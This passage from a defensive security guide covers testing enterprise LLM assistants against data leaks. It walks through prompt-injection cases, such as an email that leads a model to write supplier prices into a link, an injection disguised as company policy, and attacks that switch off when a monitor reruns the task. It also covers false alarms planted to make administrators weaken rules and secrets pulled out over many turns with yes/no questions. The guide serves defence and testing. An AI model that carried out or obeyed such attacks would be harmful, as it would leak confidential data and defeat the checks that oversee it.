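On simple website tasks, such as posting a comment, PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. With most models it also completed more tasks than an ordinary agent, because the planted instructions often distracted the ordinary agent. So labels can make an assistant more useful in some settings, though about 40% of the AgentDojo tasks still failed or needed a person.

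The person who approves actions can undo the protection by approving a harmful one. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals when no attack was under way. For attacks, they assumed that a person would review and stop every harmful action, so their security result doesn't account for careless approvals. They also warn that an attacker might manipulate what the approval request shows.

PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse an untrusted text, which changes its label to trusted. If a genuine email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But the buyer could easily endorse the hostile email, because it looks much like one from the real supplier. Every instruction in it would then count as trusted.

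The damage from a mistaken endorsement depends on how the company combines its rules. Kolluri and colleagues let a tool send data out if either the trust rule or the reader rule is satisfied. A buyer can then deliberately send a price to a new supplier, but one mistaken endorsement could let the prices go to anyone. They chose not to offer a similar button for lifting confidentiality, because whether private data may be released depends on the recipient and purpose.

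A company can require both rules for its most sensitive data. Endorsing the email would then let its instructions influence the assistant but would not add the sender to the price file's permitted readers. To release the prices, the buyer would have to approve that specific transfer on a screen showing the destination and the original source of the figures.

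## Which errors let data out, and how to test for them

A buyer approving the wrong transfer is only one way the supplier's prices can leak. Each control can fail in its own way, and whether data then leaks depends on which later checks still apply. The table lists eight errors, most of them from the supplier example.

| Error | Leak it permits | Later check that could stop it | Test that exposes it |
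|---|---|---|---|
| Missed data | The classifier overlooks the salary note, which goes to the model provider | None for the provider; a reader rule before the answer appears | Hide dummy salaries in ordinary prose without a marking |
| Wrong class | The classifier takes a card number for a phone number, which the company only logs | None for the provider; a destination rule for outsiders | Include a record of every class and check the action taken |
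| Wrong span | The gateway masks this year's price but not last year's | A search of the masked prompt for known prices | Search what the provider receives for every protected value |
| Wrong origin | A colleague forwards the hostile email, which then counts as trusted | A rule on who may read the prices | Send a marked message by every path and read its label |
| Missed injection | The model puts the prices in a link | A destination rule | Let an attacker revise the email after each failure |
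| Wrong destination | An approved address forwards the prices to an outsider | Limits on what the forwarding server may contact | Send each approved address a request that names a test server |
| Correct verdict not enforced | The assistant reads a file that a rule excludes | A destination rule | Ask about a labelled dummy item in every location |
| Planted false alarm | An outsider's text blocks so many questions that an administrator relaxes the rule, and real data then passes | Any rule that the exception does not cover | Plant harmless trigger text and see which rules staff relax |

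A prompt cannot be recalled once the gateway has sent it, so no later check can stop missed or misclassified data from leaking to the provider. For leaks to outsiders, a destination rule is the last check for several of these errors. A mistake in that rule, such as allowing the forwarding addresses in the Copilot disclosures, can therefore undo a lot of other protection.

Testing can easily miss an error in a detector's span, the exact stretch of text it marks. If the gateway turns "14.20, last year 13.60" into "[PRICE], last year 13.60", a test that counts any overlap as a catch will record a success, even though the provider has received last year's price.

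A control can also appear to work when it identifies sensitive data but doesn't block it. During the CW1226324 fault, Copilot summarised emails even though they were correctly labelled. A rule left in detect mode also lets data through, because it only logs its findings. Testers therefore have to inspect what the provider or the test server receives, as well as the gateway's log.

Text is likely to be labelled with the wrong origin wherever it passes from one system to another. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that none of the labelling schemes they surveyed specifies clearly enough how a program should assign origins in practice. One hard case is text that an outsider has persuaded an employee to paste into a question.

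### A perfect classifier that still permits the leak

Suppose the data classifier never makes a mistake. Suppose also that the manufacturer runs the model on its own machines, so the real prices may enter the prompt.

The classifier marks the price file as confidential purchasing data, the salary note as personnel data, and the question and the email as internal. All four labels are correct. The gateway removes the salary note, which the buyer is not allowed to read, and passes everything else, which the buyer is allowed to read. The model then follows the email's instruction and writes a link that ends in the prices 14.20 and 13.60. When the buyer clicks the link, the email's sender receives the prices.

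The company forbids sending prices to that server, but the link did not exist when the classifier ran. The rule depends on both the class of the data and its destination, and the classifier determines only the class. Running it again on the answer would not help, because it would correctly find confidential prices that the reader is entitled to see. Only a check on whether the prices may be sent to the link's address can detect the violation. A classifier with 100% accuracy could therefore still let through any number of these leaks.

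With an outside provider, the gateway would send surrogates instead of the prices, but it could still restore the real ones inside the link.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the model's context lacks the facts that decide whether an action breaks a policy. Agents violated the policy in 95.3% of the risky cases. Writing the policy into the prompt reduced this to 40.7% (122 of 300 cases), but the rate ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The paper also tested a separate enforcement program that had all the relevant facts. It raised five false alarms in 599 runs and missed 37 violations. Access to the facts helps a great deal, but the program also has to apply the policy to them correctly.

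### False alarms that lead to a weaker rule

A false alarm does not itself release data, but it can cause someone to weaken the control. PolicyGuard would stop about 300 of 10,000 harmless prompts at its false-alarm rate of 3.0%. Park and colleagues give a 95% interval of 1.9% to 4.8% for that rate, so the number could plausibly be from 190 to 480.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare real leaks are. If employees also sent 100 prompts with protected data, PolicyGuard would stop about 97 of them, and roughly three in four alarms would be false. If they sent only ten such prompts, about 97% of the alarms would be false. An administrator seeing those alarms would have good reason to relax the rule, even though it was working as well as it did in testing.

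Adding rules increases the number of false alarms. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) warns that when a system checks 23 rules on every action, a few false alarms per rule add up to many interruptions. If each rule had a false-alarm rate of 0.5% and the errors were independent, about 11% of harmless actions would trigger at least one false alarm.

An outsider might cause such alarms on purpose. Suppose someone sends the purchasing department a series of emails full of phrases that the injection detector flags. Every question that retrieves one of these emails gets blocked. After a week of complaints, an administrator exempts supplier mail from the check, and the next hostile email goes through uninspected.

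*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrates the first half of this attack in laboratory experiments, where an attacker exploits a safeguard's false positives to block legitimate requests. The second half, in which planted alarms lead an administrator to loosen a rule and data then escapes, is plausible, but there appears to be no public record of it happening.

A company can reduce the pressure by dropping a suspicious passage instead of blocking the whole question. An exception should cover as little as possible and expire automatically. The company may also be able to correct the rule without weakening it. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* reports that adding examples and counterexamples to a rule improved detection for 22 of 23 models in a follow-up test. Broad rules left the models to decide which cases counted, and the models decided inconsistently.

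### Why published miss rates do not multiply

For the hostile email to succeed, several things have to go wrong in turn. Let R mean that the search step puts the email and the price file in the same prompt, D that the injection detector passes the email, F that the model follows it, X that the exit check allows the link, and C that the buyer clicks. A vertical bar means "given that". The probability of a leak is then:

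P(leak) = P(R) × P(D | R) × P(F | R, D) × P(X | R, D, F) × P(C | R, D, F, X)

This product is always correct, but each factor after the first is a conditional probability. The third, for example, is the chance that the model follows instructions in an email that has got past the detector. Published tests usually report a different rate, the share of all attacks in a collection that the model follows.

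Multiplying average failure rates can greatly understate how often an attack gets past every control. Suppose that, over a set of attacks, the detector misses 20%, the model follows 10%, and the exit check would let 5% through. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1%. But suppose the model follows 40% of the attacks that pass the detector, because these are worded like ordinary requests, and the exit check passes half of what remains, because the same careful attackers disguise the prices. The joint rate is then 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 4%, which is forty times as high. These figures are invented, but both results are compatible with the same three averages. The averages guarantee only that the joint rate cannot exceed the smallest of them, here 5%.

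The failures tend to occur together because the attacker's text reaches several of the checks. The email's wording directly affects the detector and the model. It also affects the exit check, since the attacker can use the email to instruct the model to write 25.31 instead of 14.20, and it can affect the buyer's decision to click.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested detectors by attacking them and the model behind them at the same time. Their software revised each injection using the detector's score as feedback. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model, more than 90% of the attacks succeeded against three of the four detectors, and 71% succeeded against the fourth, PIGuard. Adding more detectors did not solve the problem. One successful injection stated that company policy required the assistant to log a calendar change by deleting a certain file. A detector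 can hardly flag that sentence without also flagging many genuine office emails. An outsider normally cannot see a detector's score, so these rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve.

The dependence can also help the defender. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a program that checks an agent's tool calls against written permissions and uses a language model to update them. Ordinary attacks succeeded in 4.2% of cases. When the researchers disguised the harmful action as a routine step to fool the model that updates the permissions, the success rate fell to 2.6%. They think the softer wording made the agent less likely to obey. The agent was a small model and they tried only one kind of disguise, so an attacker might still find wording that works on both the agent and the model that updates the permissions.

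Even the correct joint rate for a collection of attacks is an average over its texts, but an attacker who can test the system will send the text that works best against the whole chain. The company therefore has to test the chain with every check switched on, against an attacker who tries to get through all of them. A rule that only compares the address with a list is less affected by the attacker's wording.

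### What a few hundred trials can show

PolicyGuard missed 13 of 368 prompts, or 3.5%. If an attacker or a careless employee makes 20 independent attempts, each with a 3.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.965²⁰, or about 51%.

The 3.5% miss rate is uncertain. With 13 misses in 368 trials, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 2.1% to 6.0%, so the chance of at least one miss in 20 attempts could be anywhere from about 35% to 71%. These ranges are probably too narrow, because prompts from the same template are likely to succeed or fail together.

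Real attempts are not independent either, as the results for Claude Opus 4.6 showed, so a company should measure the success rate after several different numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for the first attempt.

Even when a test finds no misses, the true miss rate p may also be above zero. The chance of seeing no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n.

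| Trials without a miss | Upper limit on the miss rate | Chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 64% |
| 300 | 1% | 18% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2% |

Supporting a 1% upper limit on the miss rate takes about 300 trials if there are no misses, and about 470 if there is one. PolicyGuard's perfect score on 217 unseen prompts is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the prompts it should have blocked count towards the miss rate. If those were about half the set, the upper limit is nearly 3%.

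The limit also applies only to leaks that the test can detect. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) put three secrets in a model's system instructions and had an automated attacker try to extract them. An output filter that blocked any answer containing text from those instructions let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. By the formula, the leak rate is below 0.02%. But the filter and the scoring program both searched for exact text. If the model had written a secret in Base64, the filter would have passed it and the scoring program would have counted no leak. The researchers, most of whom work for Swept AI, which sells such testing, acknowledge this.

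The attacker's strength matters just as much. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a Google DeepMind report, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) assigned sixteen cooperating agents to each of 100 simulated tasks. The agents succeeded if they made the target model call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. Agents running on any of three smaller Gemini models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts per task.

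No successes in 100 tasks would suggest an upper limit of 3% on the attack success rate. But when the attacking agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon itself, they succeeded on 13% of the tasks within 150 attempts and on 34% within the full 320. The researchers had switched off the defences outside the model, so these rates don't apply to Google's products. Still, the results show that a resistance figure means little without the attacker's model and the number of attempts.

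### Secrets extracted over several turns

Like most of the detectors described so far, PolicyGuard checks each prompt separately. An attacker can get around this by spreading the extraction over many requests, none of which contains or asks for the whole secret.

Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai (2025), in *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems*, simulated this with an assistant modelled on Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker was an insider, or someone who had tricked an employee into helping, and wanted a document they had no right to read. The assistant had a classifier for injections and instructions not to reveal confidential material. A direct request would normally fail, so the attacker began with general questions about the document's subject, then asked for help with missing words or for yes-or-no answers. In one case study, the attacker reconstructed a 500-word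 confidential report with 90% accuracy over 20 turns.

A series of answers that each seem harmless can reveal a whole secret. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and one truthful yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit. If a secret has H bits and each answer reveals b bits on average, the attacker needs at least H/b answers. Balashov and colleagues use the example of a nine-digit project code. There are a billion possible codes, or about 30 bits, so 30 well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to find the right one. The first might be whether the code is above 500 million, and each later question halves the remaining range.

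The same method would work on the supplier's prices. Suppose a temporary worker is allowed to use the assistant but not to see the price file, and a permissions mistake lets the search step retrieve it. The worker asks whether part 7731 costs more than ten euros, then whether it costs more than fifteen, and has the exact price after about eleven answers. A test that examines one answer at a time would miss this leak, because each answer is only "yes" or "no" and neither is protected data.

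The study is better evidence that such attacks are possible than of how often they work, because it is a simulation and describes the 20-turn case only briefly. The attack also depends on the assistant retrieving a document that the attacker isn't allowed to open, which correct permissions would prevent. Balashov and colleagues give two different catch rates for their attack detector at a 5% false-alarm rate, 96% in the text and 75% in a table. Neither figure is a sound basis for choosing a product.

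A long attack gives the defender more chances to notice it. If each turn had an independent 5% chance of setting off an alarm, 20 turns would set off at least one 64% of the time. But at PolicyGuard's false-alarm rate, a harmless conversation of the same length would also set off an alarm 46% of the time. The company therefore has to set a separate threshold for a conversation detector, using whole conversations instead of single prompts.

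Short tests can also mislead when the attacker learns from each failure. Deep and colleagues first ran 25 rounds of ten attacks against each defence, and several defences that relied on the model to follow instructions leaked only fragments. In longer runs, all of these leaked most or all of the protected text. The one that lasted longest, which placed security rules before and after the user's text, held until round 277. The attacker typically made almost no progress for many rounds and then broke through in a single round, so a low early score was a poor predictor of later leaks.

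### An acceptance test

A company can combine these lessons in a test that the whole system has to pass before employees use it. Testers should run the test on a copy of the system that has the same settings as the live version but no real data. They should write down the pass criteria beforehand, including the highest acceptable miss rate, the number of trials and the number of attempts each attacker gets.

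Test prompts should resemble what the gateway will receive. For the supplier example, that means a buyer's question, part of a price file without its heading, a misplaced salary note and an outside email, joined in the application's format. Half of the emails should be harmless requests from suppliers, so that the test also measures false alarms. Testers should also vary the order and length of the passages and put protected data at the end of the prompt, which a detector might not scan.

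Testers also have to record how many harmless questions the assistant answers properly, because a gateway that blocked everything would pass any test that counted only leaks. In the trial by Narisetty and colleagues, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

#### Marked dummy records

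Dummy records let testers recognise a leak without risking real data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) uses three kinds, and the table shows them adapted to the supplier example.

| Kind of record | Example | How testers find it in outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Unique marker | A part number that exists nowhere else, such as QX-TEST-5518 | Exact search |
| Realistic value | An invented card number that passes the Luhn check | Pattern matching |
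| Fact in ordinary words | "The supplier accepted a smaller rise in return for a two-year extension" | A model or a person who compares meanings |

A test with only the first kind would be easy to score but would miss most leaks. When El Yagoubi and colleagues compared scoring methods on 1,000 labelled segments, an exact search for markers found 8% of the leaks. Pattern matching raised this to 18%, and adding a language model as a judge raised it to 93%. These percentages depend on how much of the dummy data was ordinary prose, but a company's confidential files also contain plenty of prose.

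The judge also makes mistakes. With all three methods combined, 4.8% of the harmless segments counted as leaks. Nasr and colleagues warn that an attack can fool an automated judge, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand. Testers should also check by hand every reported leak and a sample of the answers the judge marked safe.

#### Every exit route

Testers should try to get a dummy record out by each route the assistant has, including links, images, search queries, other tool calls, saved files and code. Each attempt should point to a server the company controls, and it counts as a leak if that server receives the data. In ReLeak's file attack, the data left up to eight minutes after the conversation ended, so the server has to keep listening after each test conversation ends.

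The assistant may also expose data internally. El Yagoubi and colleagues examined systems in which one AI agent gives work to others. They counted a violation when sensitive data that the task did not require appeared in the final answer, a message between agents or shared memory. They found violations in 68.9% of runs, but in the final answer in only 27.2%. Checking only final answers would therefore miss about 61% of the runs with a violation. The paper reports this figure as 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is the share of all runs.

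The models in that study are old, and data in a message between agents has not yet reached an outsider. But whatever the assistant keeps in memory or writes to a log can enter a later prompt or reach staff who aren't authorized to see it, so testers should search these places for the dummy records too.

#### Attackers who adapt

Testing takes the least effort when it begins with published attacks and uses stronger ones only where those fail. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a test with three stages. The first uses an existing attack, the second rewrites it so that it no longer looks like a typical injection, and the third has a language model revise it for ten rounds against the specific defence. The Sanitizer, one of the defences tested, had a noticeable failure rate only in the third stage.

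Some of the defences that Deep and colleagues tested broke late, so ten rounds is a modest number. A company with valuable data should allow hundreds of attempts, use the strongest model it can get as the attacker, and also hire people to attack the system. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition in which more than 500 people together succeeded on every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded on 69% of them.

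The attackers in a test should know the policy and the defences. Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON, which runs the model a second time on a harmless summarising task and compares the tool calls. Knowing the design raised their success rate from 76% to 95%, because their attack software learned to add a note that switched the injection off whenever the task was a summary.

For systems that enforce labels, Narisetty and colleagues also recommend testing attacks on other parts of the design. An attacker might try to get text labelled with a false origin, persuade the user to approve an action, or learn something by observing which actions the system blocks.

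Testers should also run each attack with the control switched off. In one part of the Progent trial, a perfect score was no evidence that Progent worked, because no attack succeeded even without it. The small model never acted on the injected instructions while answering simple questions.

#### Conversations and approvals

Some tests should last at least 20 turns, with an attacker trying to extract a dummy record piece by piece. Testers should score how much of the record someone could reconstruct from everything that left the system during the conversation. If the assistant has memory, the attacker should also be able to continue in a new session.

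An injected instruction can also take effect well after the model reads it. To test for this, a tester might have the buyer open the hostile email in one turn and ask about prices several turns later. If an action needs approval, the test should include employees who don't know which requests are hostile, because approving a harmful request by mistake is one of the likelier failures.

#### Forced outages

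Testers should make each check fail in turn. They can stop the data classifier, delay its reply past the time limit, make it return a malformed answer, cut off the service that stores the policies, and send a prompt too long to scan in full. In each case, the provider or the test server should receive nothing. PolicyGuard's default limit is ten seconds, so an "allow" reply that arrives after eleven should still result in a block.

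This part of the test covers attacks as well as accidents because *From Shield to Target* (2026) shows that planted text can exhaust a model-based check, which lets harmful actions through if the system fails open. Testers should also confirm that queued requests still go through the check when the service recovers.

#### Testing again after a change

A passed test applies only to the configuration tested. PolicyGuard's catch rate depended heavily on the model, and edits to a policy can matter as much. When Park and colleagues removed the definition of prompt injection from their policy, the share of prompts it stopped fell by 46.8 percentage points. The company therefore has to repeat the test after any change to the model, the policy, a detector, the list of approved addresses or the search step. Vendors may change some of these without notice, so the company should also run a short version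 every day, with one dummy record for each rule and exit route.

Repeating old attacks shows whether an update has broken something, but not whether the system can resist new attacks. Balashov and colleagues trained a model on 30 attacks that had succeeded against it. The model then resisted 25 of them, but new variants still got through. Each full test should therefore include attacks that nobody has used to adjust the system.

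Attackers improve even when the company changes nothing. The results from Kurakin and colleagues suggest repeating the adaptive part of the test whenever a clearly stronger model becomes available. Between tests, the company can keep a few dummy records in the live system and raise an alert if one appears in outgoing traffic. Balashov and colleagues used decoy secrets this way to catch new attacks early.
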